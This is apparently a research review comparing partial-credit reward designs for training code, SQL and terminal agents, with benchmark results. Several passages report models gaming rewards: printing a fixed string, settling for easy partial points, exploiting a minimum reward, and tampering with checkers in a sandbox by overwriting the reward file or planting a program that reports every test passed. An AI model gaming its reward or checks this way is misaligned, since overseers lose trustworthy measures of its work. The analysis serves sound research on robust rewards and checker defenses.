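Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 problems from TACO, a programming dataset unrelated to the tool-use method of the same name. DeepCoder's developers had already filtered the problems, which have between 6 and 1,440 tests each and 104 on average. Each batch contained 32 problems, with ten rollouts per problem. They trained some models to write one program per attempt and others to write up to four, and compared VeRPO with GRPO trained on a binary reward.

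With a single program per attempt, VeRPO's average pass@1 over six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher. With several turns, the average gain was about 3.1 points. The largest gain was 8.83 points, on problems from the contest site Codeforces, where pass@1 rose from 31.61% to 40.44%. VeRPO also scored higher than training with a learned reward model, which collapsed with several turns.

A group gives no training signal when all its rollouts earn the same reward. This happened in 60–70% of groups throughout training under binary reward, but under VeRPO's denser reward the share stayed below 25% and kept falling. Li and colleagues later found that a denser signal does not necessarily improve the final model, so the drop in groups without a signal explains VeRPO's gain only if the weights also improve the direction of training.

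VeRPO adds little computation because it calculates pass rates from test results that training already collects. Calculating the extra advantages took 0.10 seconds per training step, under 0.02% of the total time, and used no additional GPU memory. This figure doesn't include any extra time spent running tests. VeRPO needs the result of every test, whereas a checker that gives a binary reward can stop at a program's first failed test.

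### Which part of the method helped

The ablations, which all use several turns, are clearer than the main comparison. The table shows pass@1 in percent on three of the benchmarks. "Whole-suite reward" here means the version that gives a smaller reward for later success and does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Reward | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, standard GRPO | 60.91 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
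| Whole-suite reward only | 61.58 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Whole-suite + plain pass rate | 61.23 | 32.00 | 35.75 |
| Whole-suite + difficulty weights | 60.00 | 30.57 | 35.11 |
| Whole-suite + density-corrected weights | 62.52 | 33.07 | 40.44 |
| Plain pass rate only | 59.45 | 29.64 | 33.36 |
| Difficulty weights only | 59.78 | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| Density-corrected weights only | 62.12 | 31.14 | 37.62 |

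Partial credit accounts for 5.8 of the 8.83 points gained on Codeforces. About three more come from the whole-suite reward's different normalisation and its preference for early success, since that reward alone reached 34.68%. On BigCodeBench, which tests practical programming with software libraries, partial credit added less than one point.

Training on plain pass rates alone did worse than standard binary training on BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, but better on Codeforces. Wang and colleagues say both simpler forms of partial credit did worse than binary training on Codeforces too, but their own scores contradict this. The scores better support their broader point that neither form came close to the density-corrected weights, with or without the whole-suite reward.

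These results largely agree with the Nanjing finding. Difficulty weights without the density correction brought little or no improvement to a model that already received the whole-suite reward, even though VeRPO updated the weights throughout training. The two studies also differ in several other ways, and the experiments isolate the effects of only some of them.

- **Density correction.** Adding it to the difficulty weights raised the Codeforces score from 35.11% to 40.44%. No run used the density correction with equal difficulty weights, so it is unclear whether difficulty has to enter the formula at all.
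- **Whole-suite reward.** Removing it from the full method lowered the Codeforces score to 37.62%. The Nanjing runs with weighted tests had no separate reward of this kind, beyond the full marks that a complete solution earns.
- **Several turns.** VeRPO's average gain was much smaller with one program per attempt, the setting that the Nanjing study used. It was still positive.
- **Updated weights.** Wang and colleagues did not test their formula with weights fixed in advance. The Nanjing weights also measured difficulty differently, by ranking the tests within each problem. A test that 88% of programs pass could count as hard if most of the problem's other tests were easier still.

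The comparison that favours the density correction may be flawed, because the correction also shrinks the reward. With α = 2 and 104 tests, the uncorrected weights sum to between 14 and 104, while the whole-suite reward never exceeds 0.95. Unless the researchers rescaled the uncorrected weights, partial credit would have far outweighed the whole-suite reward in the run without the correction. This would explain why difficulty weights scored almost the same on Codeforces with the whole-suite reward (35.11%) as without it (35.23%). A run with difficulty weights scaled to sum to 1 would show how much of the gain comes from treating similar tests as a cluster.

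Xu and colleagues independently tested an adapted version of VeRPO on software repair. Training remained stable, unlike with plain pass rates or fixed difficulty weights. VeRPO's pass@1 was slightly lower than a binary reward's on SWE-bench Verified (34.45% against 34.63%) but higher on the Python part of the harder SWE-bench Pro (19.50% against 16.54%). The researchers trained each model only once, so the three-point lead is encouraging but tentative.

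CodeLift groups tests by behaviour instead of by pass rate. It puts two tests in one group only if exactly the same patches pass both, then weights each group according to how many distinct kinds of patch fail it. For example, in one issue from the data library pandas, three tests checked for the same deprecation warning in three classes, while two other requirements had one test each. A patch that met only the warning requirement passed seven of nine tests, and a patch that met only the other two passed six. CodeLift scored the first patch 0.375 and the second 0.625.

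VeRPO's density estimate can treat tests as redundant when they are not. If half the programs pass one test and the other half pass another, the two tests have the same pass rate and share a single allowance of weight, although they check different things. CodeLift treats them as separate tests. Without its additional credit for intermediate versions of a patch, CodeLift scored 35.83% on SWE-bench Verified and 19.88% on Pro, slightly above VeRPO on both.

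### When the rarely passed test is wrong

A test may have a low pass rate because it is difficult or because it is faulty. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) checked the tests for 2,000 programming problems and found that only 81.84% of TACO's tests obeyed the limits stated in the problems. The subset that Wang and colleagues used may be cleaner, since DeepCoder's developers had filtered it.

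Some faults come from how the checker compares answers. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes a TACO problem that asks for the quotient of two integers and allows an error of up to 0.001. A correct program printed ten decimal places and failed, because the checker compared the output with the stored answer character by character. If only a few programs in a group happen to print the expected number of digits, VeRPO counts the test as hard and gives it a large weight.

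Software repair has similar cases. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a test in the data-versioning tool DVC that relies on a private method and a private flag, neither of which appears in the issue, so an agent can fix the reported problem and still fail the test.

If no program in the group passes a faulty test, the partial reward is unaffected, but the binary reward is 0 for every program, including correct ones, so partial credit is the only signal left. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed a reward for this situation. The reward is 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none and one tenth of the pass rate otherwise. On LiveCodeBench, it beat a binary reward by 0.55 points when a validator had removed invalid tests from the training set, and by 1.19 points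 when the invalid tests stayed in. The difference between the two gains is small but in the expected direction. A manual inspection found that about 10% of the tests the validator accepted were still invalid.

That reward gives all tests equal weight, so one faulty test can change the partial score only slightly. A faulty test can distort VeRPO's reward more when a few wrong programs pass it. Suppose one of the two hard tests in the earlier example has a wrong expected answer, and program B passes it only because B has the matching bug. B still earns 0.71, while A earns 0.41 for passing all eight easy tests. The problem may grow during training, because the difficulty weights of the sound tests fall as the policy learns to pass them, while a test that correct programs fail keeps its high weight.

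Developers can look for such tests by running programs already known to be correct. *COBALT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning was very sensitive to noise in TACO, and it kept a problem only if at least one of up to 16 reference programs passed all of the problem's tests. This filter does not catch a test that accepts only one reference program's output format.

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) notes that when many accepted programs fail a test, the test may be wrong, or the programs may share a bug that earlier tests missed. On one problem, new tests cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the pass rate of supposedly correct programs also fell, from 100% to 80.52%. Manual inspection suggested that the problem was hard and that the original tests had missed many of its subtleties. On another problem, the new tests exposed a wrong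 program only by using inputs so large that most correct programs ran out of time.

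## Points for code that runs and database queries that nearly match

A pass-rate reward can distinguish between the programs in a group only if at least one of them passes a test. A weak model's programs may all crash or print nothing, so they all get a reward of 0. Some developers therefore reward smaller achievements, such as code that parses or runs. Others, mainly those who train models to write database queries, reward resemblance to a known correct answer. The evidence for rewarding code merely because it runs comes mostly from very small studies. For database queries, graded rewards have made small models more accurate, and the largest gain in a direct comparison came from grading a query's result instead of its text.

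### A ladder from syntax to output

*CodeRL* (2022), an early method for training code models on unit tests, gave each program one of four rewards: −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it stopped with a runtime error, −0.3 if it ran but failed any tests, no matter how many, and +1.0 if it passed them all.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, designed a reward with more levels of partial credit for Python programs that read input and print an answer. They had run three open models on competition problems and found that about 60% of failures were wrong output and about 25% were no output. Programs with no output typically computed a value but never printed it. A pass-rate reward gives such a program 0, the same as a syntax error, even though it may only be missing one statement.

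| Furthest stage the program reaches | Functional score |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4k/T |

The total reward is 0.6 times the functional score plus 0.4 times a security score. The security score is 1 if Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky patterns, finds none.

### What one printed line earns

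A program that only prints "hello" parses, runs and produces output, so its functional score is 0.6. Bandit reports no issues, so the total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, compared with 1 for a full solution.

This becomes a trap when real attempts often crash. Once a model has learned to print one line, a serious attempt can add at most 0.4 to the functional score, in proportion to the tests it passes, and a crash costs 0.4. Suppose an attempt always parses, runs and prints with probability q, and then passes a share s of the tests on average. Its expected functional score is

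q(0.6 + 0.4s) + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.4q(1 + s)

This is higher than 0.6 only if q(1 + s) is greater than 1. An attempt that passes a tenth of the tests has to run more than 91% of the time to be worth making. If it passes none, it never scores higher than the printed line.

The size of the steps matters as much as their number. If every serious attempt either solves the whole problem or crashes, serious attempts earn more on average than printing a line on this scale only when they succeed more than half the time. On CodeRL's scale, a success rate of 19% is enough, because solving the problem earns much more than merely running. With a binary reward, any success rate above zero is enough. The models in *Agnostics* that learned to print a fixed string instead of solving the problem did so for a reward of only 0.2.

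### Results from small models

Sijwali and Saha fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on programming problems, then trained it further with several variants of PPO. They tested each version on 20 problems. The fine-tuned model wrote 9 programs with valid syntax, two PPO variants wrote 3 and 5, and a variant with an additional phase of PPO wrote 12. One of those 12 programs passed at least one test, and no program from the other versions passed any. The difference between 9 and 12 valid programs could easily be due to chance, and the study did not compare otherwise identical runs with and without partial credit.

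The average rewards that Sijwali and Saha report, 0.40 and 0.41, are also inconsistent with their reward scale. Bandit found no security issues in any program, so the 45% of the fine-tuned model's programs that parsed should have brought its average to at least 0.45. The evaluation may have used a different functional score from the one in the table.

Their follow-up, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models*, used 100 problems and a model of the same size. Training began with a binary reward and then switched to partial credit. The model wrote valid syntax for 63% of the problems and passed at least one test on 9%. Partial credit from the start reached only 27% valid syntax, and training with a binary reward alone left the model worse than fine-tuning had. Switching from binary reward to partial credit is the reverse of the warm-up that Sun and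 colleagues used on their factory puzzles, and it is unclear why it worked better than either reward alone. Passing one test is a low bar, since a program that prints a fixed answer can sometimes do it.

*Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* reports a much larger effect from a reward that combines syntax, correctness, style, security and successful runs in a simulator. Pass@1 rose by 19 points on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. That gain comes from the combined reward, so it gives little information about the value of points for syntax.

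### Two rewards for writing database queries

Text-to-SQL turns a plain-language question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The checker runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. In 2025, two research teams published opposite approaches to the reward.

Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, wanted partly correct queries to earn more than hopeless ones. They used a weighted sum of six scores, each between 0 and 1:

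R = 3 × execution + 2 × judge + syntax + schema + text + format

- **Execution** is 1 if the query returns the same result as the reference.
- **Judge** is a language model's rating of a wrong query against the reference. A correct query gets 1 automatically.
- **Syntax** is 1 if the query is valid.
- **Schema** measures whether the query uses the right tables and columns. It is the number of tables and columns that appear in both queries, divided by the number that appear in either (the Jaccard similarity).
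- **Text** is the same ratio for pairs of neighbouring words.
- **Format** is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the required layout.

Pourreza and colleagues chose the weights so that no wrong query could outscore a correct one. A wrong query can earn at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. A correct query in the right format earns at least 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, even if it has nothing in common with the reference. A correct query in the wrong format earns at least 6, which ties the best wrong query, so 3 is the smallest execution weight that prevents a wrong query from scoring higher. This does not show that these weights train a better model than others would.

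Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, used a much simpler reward:

- 1 if the result matches the reference result
- 0.1 if the query runs but returns something else
- 0 otherwise

They argued that elaborate rewards encourage reward hacking. In their trials, models given finer-grained rewards became "lazy" and settled for easy points instead of writing a correct query, though they published no figures for those runs. Their reward also spares developers the cost of calling a judge model on every wrong query.

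### How similarity can punish a correct query

*Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a query for female students that searches for 'Female' in a database that stores 'F'. An execution reward gives it 0, the same as an invented query. A similarity score gives it more, but may also rank it above a correct query that looks less like the reference. The table applies the *Reasoning-SQL* formula to three ways of counting the students, with the text split at spaces and the syntax and format assumed to be valid.

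| Query | Correct | Text score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'F'` (reference) | Yes | 1 | 9 |
| `SELECT SUM(gender = 'F') FROM students` | Yes | 0.09 | 8.09 |
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE gender = 'Female'` | No | 0.75 | 3.75 to 5.75 |

The weights score the wrong query below both correct ones, but the unusual correct query can still be penalized relative to its group. *Reasoning-SQL* samples six queries per question and subtracts the group's mean reward from each query's reward. If five match the reference and one uses `SUM`, the mean is 8.85 and the `SUM` query has an advantage of −0.76, so training makes a correct answer less likely. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which would change the advantage to −2.24, the same as a lone wrong query among five correct ones would get under a binary reward.

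The danger is greater when similarity is the main reward. *SWE-RL* (2025) trained a model to repair software by scoring how similar its solution was to the developer's. This reward needs no tests, so the model could learn from a large archive of open-source changes. But a correct patch may score low because it shares few lines with the developer's, and a patch that copies the developer's except for one wrong condition would score almost full marks.

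*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of wording by comparing the structure of the model's query with that of the reference query, clause by clause. It replaces specific values with placeholders, which hides the difference between 'F' and 'Female'. It also rewards improvement between the model's first and last queries. This could favour a poor first draft, so the weighting gives a larger reward when a correct query comes early.

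Comparison with a reference can still catch faults that execution misses. If a query joins two unnecessary tables and happens to return the right count, an execution reward gives it full marks, but its schema score falls. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues simulated GRPO without a language model and found that, with an execution reward, the rate of such harmless-looking joins was still at its initial 20% after 2,000 steps. Adding error detectors to the reward made these joins less common, even when the detectors were often wrong.

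### The benchmark numbers

Pourreza and colleagues tested their reward on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about realistic databases. Training with an execution reward alone improved a 7-billion-parameter model from 58.73% to 62.32% accuracy on the 1,534 development questions. Adding the syntax, schema and text scores one after another raised accuracy to 62.84%, 63.10% and 63.75%, and the complete reward raised it to 64.01%. The partial scores together therefore added 1.69 points, or about 26 questions, and no single addition contributed more than about ten. The text score raised the queries' overlap with the references by 3.92 points but accuracy by only 0.65, so much of what the model learned from it was probably style.

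Yao and colleagues retrained a 14-billion-parameter model on BIRD's training data alone to compare their reward with the one in *Reasoning-SQL*. They reported a lead of 2.28 points on BIRD, 66.49% against 64.21%. The comparison is unfair because 64.21% is the score of a model that Pourreza and colleagues only prompted with worked examples. The 14-billion-parameter model that Pourreza and colleagues trained scored 65.31%, which reduces the lead to 1.18 points.

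The two teams also measured differently. On Spider, an older benchmark, the same untrained model scored 79.40% in one paper and 86.6% in the other. That gap is larger than the 5.77-point lead Yao and colleagues reported on Spider, so it is more informative to compare each trained model with its own team's starting point.

| Benchmark | *Reasoning-SQL*, before and after | Gain | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, before and after | Gain |
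|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD development set | 63.10 → 65.31 | 2.2 | 61.5 → 66.49 | 5.0 |
| Spider | 79.40 → 81.43 | 2.0 | 86.6 → 87.20 | 0.6 |
| Spider-DK | 71.40 → 73.03 | 1.6 | 73.6 → 75.10 | 1.5 |

The simple reward does better on BIRD and worse on Spider, but the gains also depend on other choices. The teams filtered their training data differently, and one sampled 16 queries per question while the other sampled 6. Pourreza and colleagues also had another model narrow down the tables first. Such choices can matter more than the reward. In one of Yao and colleagues' larger runs, a better prompt template alone raised BIRD accuracy from 67.9% to 70.5%.

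### A later test under equal conditions

The 2026 revision of *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards on one model with 4 billion parameters. Two of the rewards grade the table that a query returns. They measure what share of its cells belong in the reference result, what share of the reference cells it contains, and how well the number of rows matches. A correct query earns full marks however it is written.

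| Reward | BIRD development set | Weighted average, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.0 | 61.9 |
| Correct result, plus 5% for format | 54.5 | 64.5 |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 | 56.3 | 67.7 |
| SQL-R1 (result, syntax, format and length) | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| Graded result, plus 5% for format | 55.8 | 68.5 |
| Graded result, with 0 for queries that fail to run and 0.1 for poor ones that run | 59.6 | 68.7 |

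Grading results gave the best averages, but by only about a point over Arctic-Text2SQL-R1's reward. The two graded versions were 3.8 points apart on BIRD, so small details of the formula mattered as much as the decision to grade results. The researchers used a single training seed.

The ranking changed with model size. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, Papicchio and colleagues got their best results by rewarding only correct results and format, and normalising advantages over the whole batch. At 14 billion, the minimum reward of 0.1 for queries that run began to hurt performance, and they suspect the larger model exploited it. They did not test *Reasoning-SQL*'s six-part reward, so the dispute between the two 2025 designs is unresolved.

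Grading a query by its results can also give credit for the wrong reasons. *SQL-ASTRA* (2026) compares the set of values in each column. A query that returns the right names and ages but pairs them wrongly would match perfectly, so the method caps this score below full marks, for example at 0.8.

Several later systems award partial credit for first choosing the right tables and columns. *DualSQL* (2026) grades that choice but gives no reward for a query that returns the wrong result. *ACE-SQL* (2026) compared graded and all-or-nothing rewards for the choice. Rewarding the model only when it selected exactly the right columns improved selection by 2.7 points. A graded reward improved selection by 0.8 points and made the complete system 1.5 points worse than before reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the model learned to pick plausible but incomplete sets of columns, which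 earned partial credit but lacked columns needed to write the query.

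## Counting passed checks in long command-line tasks

An agent working in a command-line terminal may issue hundreds of commands to build old software or find the change that broke a project, and the checker usually examines only the final result. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a 122-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Tencent trained for such tasks. The model, also called T1, can make more than 300 tool calls in one attempt. Its reward depends on how many of a task's checks pass, with no bonus for passing them all. During reinforcement learning, the share of tasks it fully solved on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. Without a matched run that used a binary reward, we can't tell how much of that gain came from counting checks.

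### What the count pays

The reward for an attempt is

r = P / 20

where P is the number of checks that pass when the attempt ends. Yang and colleagues chose a count over a pass rate because their training tasks vary widely in length. An agent that passes 10 of 20 checks on a long task has usually done more work than one that passes 2 of 4 on a short task, but both have a pass rate of 0.5. Under the count, the first earns 0.5 and the second 0.1.

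The divisor stays at 20 throughout training. The median task has four checks and the longest about 35, and roughly nine tasks in ten have no more than 20. Dividing by the largest count in each batch would have changed the reward for the same result from one update to the next, so the critic's training targets would have kept shifting. With a fixed divisor, the reward for a task with 35 checks can reach 1.75.

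If the training software cannot read the separate results, it uses the binary result so that a solved task never scores 0. As an odd side effect, a solved four-check task earns 1 if its separate results are missing but only 0.2 if they are intact. In a preliminary test, 93% of sampled tasks produced separate results.

An earlier version of the reward gave 1 for a solved task and 0.4 times the pass rate otherwise. Yang and colleagues kept it for comparison but report no results for it. The table shows the reward from each formula.

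| Checks passed | Solved | Count (P/20) | Pass rate | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | No | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 of 4 | Yes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 of 20 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 19 of 20 | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 20 of 20 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the count, an agent receives less than half as much reward for fully solving a four-check task as for half-finishing a 20-check task. The agent cannot choose longer tasks, because the training software assigns them, but long tasks have more influence on the model's parameters. A habit that completes a four-check task by passing its last check adds 0.05 to the reward. A habit that passes two more checks on a long task adds 0.10, even if the task remains unsolved, so training favours it twice as strongly.

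Within a single task, the count ranks attempts in the same order as a pass rate. Both therefore favour a policy that always passes eight of ten checks over one that passes all ten half the time and two the other half. The earlier version would have reversed this ranking, giving the first policy 0.32 on average and the second 0.54.

The case for counting passed checks depends on the assumption that one check represents about the same amount of work in every task. Yang and colleagues call this an approximate design principle and do not guarantee it. The work per check can be uneven, as in a benchmark task that asks for an old version of the graphics program POV-Ray. One check looks for files from the right version, another looks for the installed program, and a third compares a rendered image with a reference. The main obstacle is that the usual download server no longer has the archive. Before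 reinforcement learning, the model kept retrying that server and failed the version check. Passing that check by finding another source would add only 0.05 on T1's scale, the same as passing any other check.

### One score for a long attempt

Counting passed checks gives finer scores, but T1 still receives the whole reward at the last token, with no separate reward for individual commands. Each update uses 512 different tasks with one attempt at each, so T1 can't compute a baseline from several attempts at the same task and uses a critic instead.

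T1 uses PPO with no discounting. The advantage at token j is the sum of all later rewards and changes in the critic's prediction, in which the intermediate predictions cancel:

A_j = r − V(s_j)

Here V(s_j) is the critic's prediction just before the token. Suppose an attempt ends with 10 checks passed and a reward of 0.5. The critic predicts 0.3 at the start and 0.7 after the agent repairs a broken build. The agent then overwrites a configuration file, and the prediction falls to 0.5.

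The commands up to and including the repair have an advantage of 0.2, so training makes them more likely. The command that overwrites the file has an advantage of −0.2, because the critic's prediction before it was 0.7. GRPO would have given the repair and the overwrite the same advantage. The critic's method is still imprecise, since any harmless command between the repair and the overwrite also gets −0.2. Only an average over many attempts can distinguish harmless commands from the mistake.

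All of this depends on the critic's predictions being reasonably accurate. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by explained variance:

EV = 1 − variance of (actual reward − prediction) / variance of actual reward

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that always predicts the same number. When it is negative, subtracting the critic's prediction makes the advantages noisier. In an earlier run with an untrained critic, explained variance began at −33.6, so the errors varied about 35 times as much as the rewards. It was negative at 30 of the 58 recorded steps.

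For T1, the researchers first trained a critic for one pass over another set of tasks, then adjusted it to the new reward for two rounds before they began updating the policy. The critic's explained variance never fell below 0 and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs used different tasks and rewards, so the warm start may not account for the whole difference.

In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate made its explained variance first turn positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that better predictions from the critic cannot reveal progress that the reward doesn't measure.

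In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped software-repair attempts early and had a language model score them against a checklist written for each task. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 51.6% of test problems, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts, and used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. When two attempts had different test results, the early scores identified the better one only about 60–65% of the time. Writing the checklists also requires finished attempts and their test results.

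### Building tasks that can award partial credit

Counting passed checks requires a checker that reports each check separately. The checkers for the 14,601 tasks in the earlier run, which came from the public collection TMax-15k, report only whether the whole task passed. For T1, the researchers used tasks that they and several colleagues had generated in an earlier project with partial credit in mind. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) began with 639 working tasks and lengthened them in repeated rounds.

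1. A language model extends the task's reference solution with new work, such as diagnosing a faulty configuration.
2. It changes the environment where necessary and rewrites the checker and the instructions to match the longer solution.
3. The software runs the solution in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and keeps the task only if every check passes.
4. Accepted tasks become starting points for the next round.

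In one example, the original task was to produce six reports comparing data files, and the solution had 10 lines. After 15 rounds, the solution had grown to 347 lines, and the agent also had to repair the configuration and the data, regenerate every comparison, reconcile the counts and pass the project's tests.

In a three-round trial, 74.1% of tasks passed validation when the model extended the solution before writing the instructions, compared with 55.0% when it wrote the instructions first. The full process produced 37,484 tasks for about five cents each.

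The prompts require at least four separate checks per task: one for the evidence the agent has to find, one for an intermediate result, one for the final result, and one to reject shortcuts such as placeholder files. These checks don't represent equal amounts of work. T1's median is four checks, the minimum the prompts require, so for many tasks the count may reflect the template more than the length of the task.

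Partial credit could help most on tasks from the later rounds. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of first-round tasks within four attempts but only 2.5% of those from round 15. Its average share of checks passed fell from 97% to 17%. A binary reward would have been 0 for almost every attempt at the later tasks, but partial credit would still have rewarded the checks the model passed.

A generated checker can be wrong or easy to cheat, so Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro audit the tasks before training. It scored eight qualities, with these weights:

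| What the audit scored | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agreement between instructions and checker | 20% |
| Fairness of the checker | 15% |
| Coverage of the checker | 10% |
| Correctness of the reference solution | 15% |
| Reasonableness of the reference solution | 10% |
| Quality of the instructions (two scores) | 20% |
| Value for training | 10% |

Agreement has the largest weight because a mismatch penalises the agent for missing a requirement it never saw. The audit rejected a task outright if it had hidden requirements, leaked its tests, allowed a shortcut to the solution, or had a checker too weak to confirm the goal.

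In the first pass, the audit accepted 5,902 tasks, marked 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. The researchers then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and audited them again. The first-pass figures total 15,000, the size of the final training pool, so many of the tasks T1 trained on may have failed the first audit.

### What raised the score

Reinforcement learning for T1 started from a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts. That model solved 49.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which gives credit only for complete solutions. Ten updates raised the score to 56.2%. It stayed near that level until step 60, then reached 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110. The last figure is the highest among checkpoints tested every ten steps on the same benchmark, so it probably overstates the gain slightly.

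The average training reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps and then barely changed, while the benchmark score kept improving. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was changing which checks it passed more than how many. If so, the reward largely failed to reflect the later gains in completed tasks.

The run with a binary reward did much worse, but it also started from a weaker model, the base model before supervised fine-tuning. It rose from 43.8% to 47.2% and never reached the 49.4% at which T1 began. It also used different tasks and an untrained critic, and it lacked a technique that keeps the training software consistent with the software that generates attempts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that only a binary run with the other conditions matched would isolate the effect of the reward.

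A run with the same reward and starting model as T1, but with the full, unaudited pool of 37,484 tasks, scored 59.9% at step 70. T1 scored 61.8% at that step, a difference of about two benchmark tasks, so the audit probably explains little of the gain.

The other run kept T1's reward and tasks but used GRPO. It scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, at least three points below T1's results over the same period. GRPO needs several attempts at each task to form a baseline, so the same computing budget covers fewer tasks. This is weak evidence because only two checkpoints were scored, but it fits the Nanjing finding that pass rates brought no reliable gain without a critic.

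The evaluation's turn limits are also unclear. Yang and colleagues give a limit of 60 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of commands and output, yet T1 averaged 94.4 turns on the benchmark. In two case studies, T1 had a limit of 500 turns and the supervised model only 100, although T1 solved both tasks within 100 turns. If the main comparison also used unequal limits, part of the 14.6-point gain may come from allowing T1 more turns.

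The gains carried over to other tests. On a separate set of 100 difficult terminal tasks, the share solved rose from 28.3% to 38.0%. Within Terminal-Bench 2.1, most of the improvement came from tasks of medium difficulty, where the score rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest tasks, the score rose only from 30% to 33%.

### Attempts that keep getting longer

Each additional passed check adds 0.05 to the reward, and extra turns carry no penalty, so the model has an incentive to continue whenever another check might pass. Yang and colleagues saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably in experiments with 27-billion-parameter models. Li, Shi and colleagues trained a model of the same size with a modified reward based on the checks. Its attempts lengthened from about 20 turns to more than 30, while the average reward rose only from 0.11 to 0.14.

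Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, an additive length penalty, but attempts grew past 50 turns instead of getting shorter. They do not explain why. They also mention a second failed attempt to shape the reward but give no result for it. The final T1 run had no length penalty, and its average attempt length rose from about 10 turns to 21 and levelled off after step 60.

How the software collected attempts may have helped limit this growth. It launched 560 attempts for each update, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. This saved time, but the cancelled attempts were mostly slow ones, which often belong to the hardest tasks. The model could not learn from partial credit on those attempts because the software discarded them before checking them.

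The number of turns can also grow for reasons unrelated to the reward. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model to read, the software requests a summary and continues from that. In one run, a faulty setting made 98.3% of full summaries fail, leaving the agent with only a short fragment of its history. The agent repeated work it had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. A length penalty would have lowered the agent's reward without fixing the faulty setting.

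Even in the successful run, longer attempts were not always productive. On six tasks it failed, T1 used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40. The comparison is not entirely fair because the two models had different token limits and reasoning settings, but T1 clearly had not learned to recognise when an approach was hopeless.

### Partial credit as a measurement

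Partial credit is less risky in a benchmark than in training, because no model is learning to maximise it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, use it to measure progress on 46 tasks that often take more than an hour. Each task has several subtasks with scores r_k between 0 and 1, and the result is their weighted average:

R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

Unlike T1's count, this formula gives every task the same maximum score. T1 averaged 27.9% of that maximum on the benchmark, up from 23.6% before reinforcement learning, so it also improved on a kind of score it had not trained on.

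Li, Li and colleagues tested 17 models on the benchmark and counted a task as solved if R was at least 0.95. Of 782 attempts, 50 met that standard and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 made some progress but would have counted as failures under a pass-or-fail score, and 90 of them scored at least 0.75. Ten of the models completed no task perfectly, but their average scores still distinguished them.

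Average progress is still a poor substitute for completion. The correlation between a model's average score and the share of tasks it solved was only 0.74. In 14 attempts, the agent stopped on its own with a score of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. On one set of legal assignments, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. If the same score had been used as a training reward, they would have received most of the available reward despite stopping too soon.

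*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The benchmark has 69 software projects, each divided into 5 to 15 steps, and the agent builds each step on its own earlier code. A step earns 1 only if every check passes, and most checkers also test that earlier features still work. For steps that require faster code, the reward is the product of two binary scores, one for correct output and one for sufficient speed. A project counts as solved only if every step earns 1.

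This standard is hard to meet. A model that passed each of eight steps 81% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all eight 18.5% of the time. The best model in the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5% of projects, and 38 of the 69 projects were not solved by any model. If the training reward scored only whole projects, an agent would have nothing to learn from in most attempts. But it could not earn credit by adding three features and breaking one, as it could under T1's count.

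The two projects also protect their checkers differently. T1's checkers run inside the sandbox that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering during a run. T1's main defence is the audit of its tasks. Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own checkers and found that a background process could overwrite the file containing the reward. In another project, a planted program reported every test as passed. Zeng and colleagues now grade each step in a separate container, run the agent's code without permission to change the reward, and use their own test runner.

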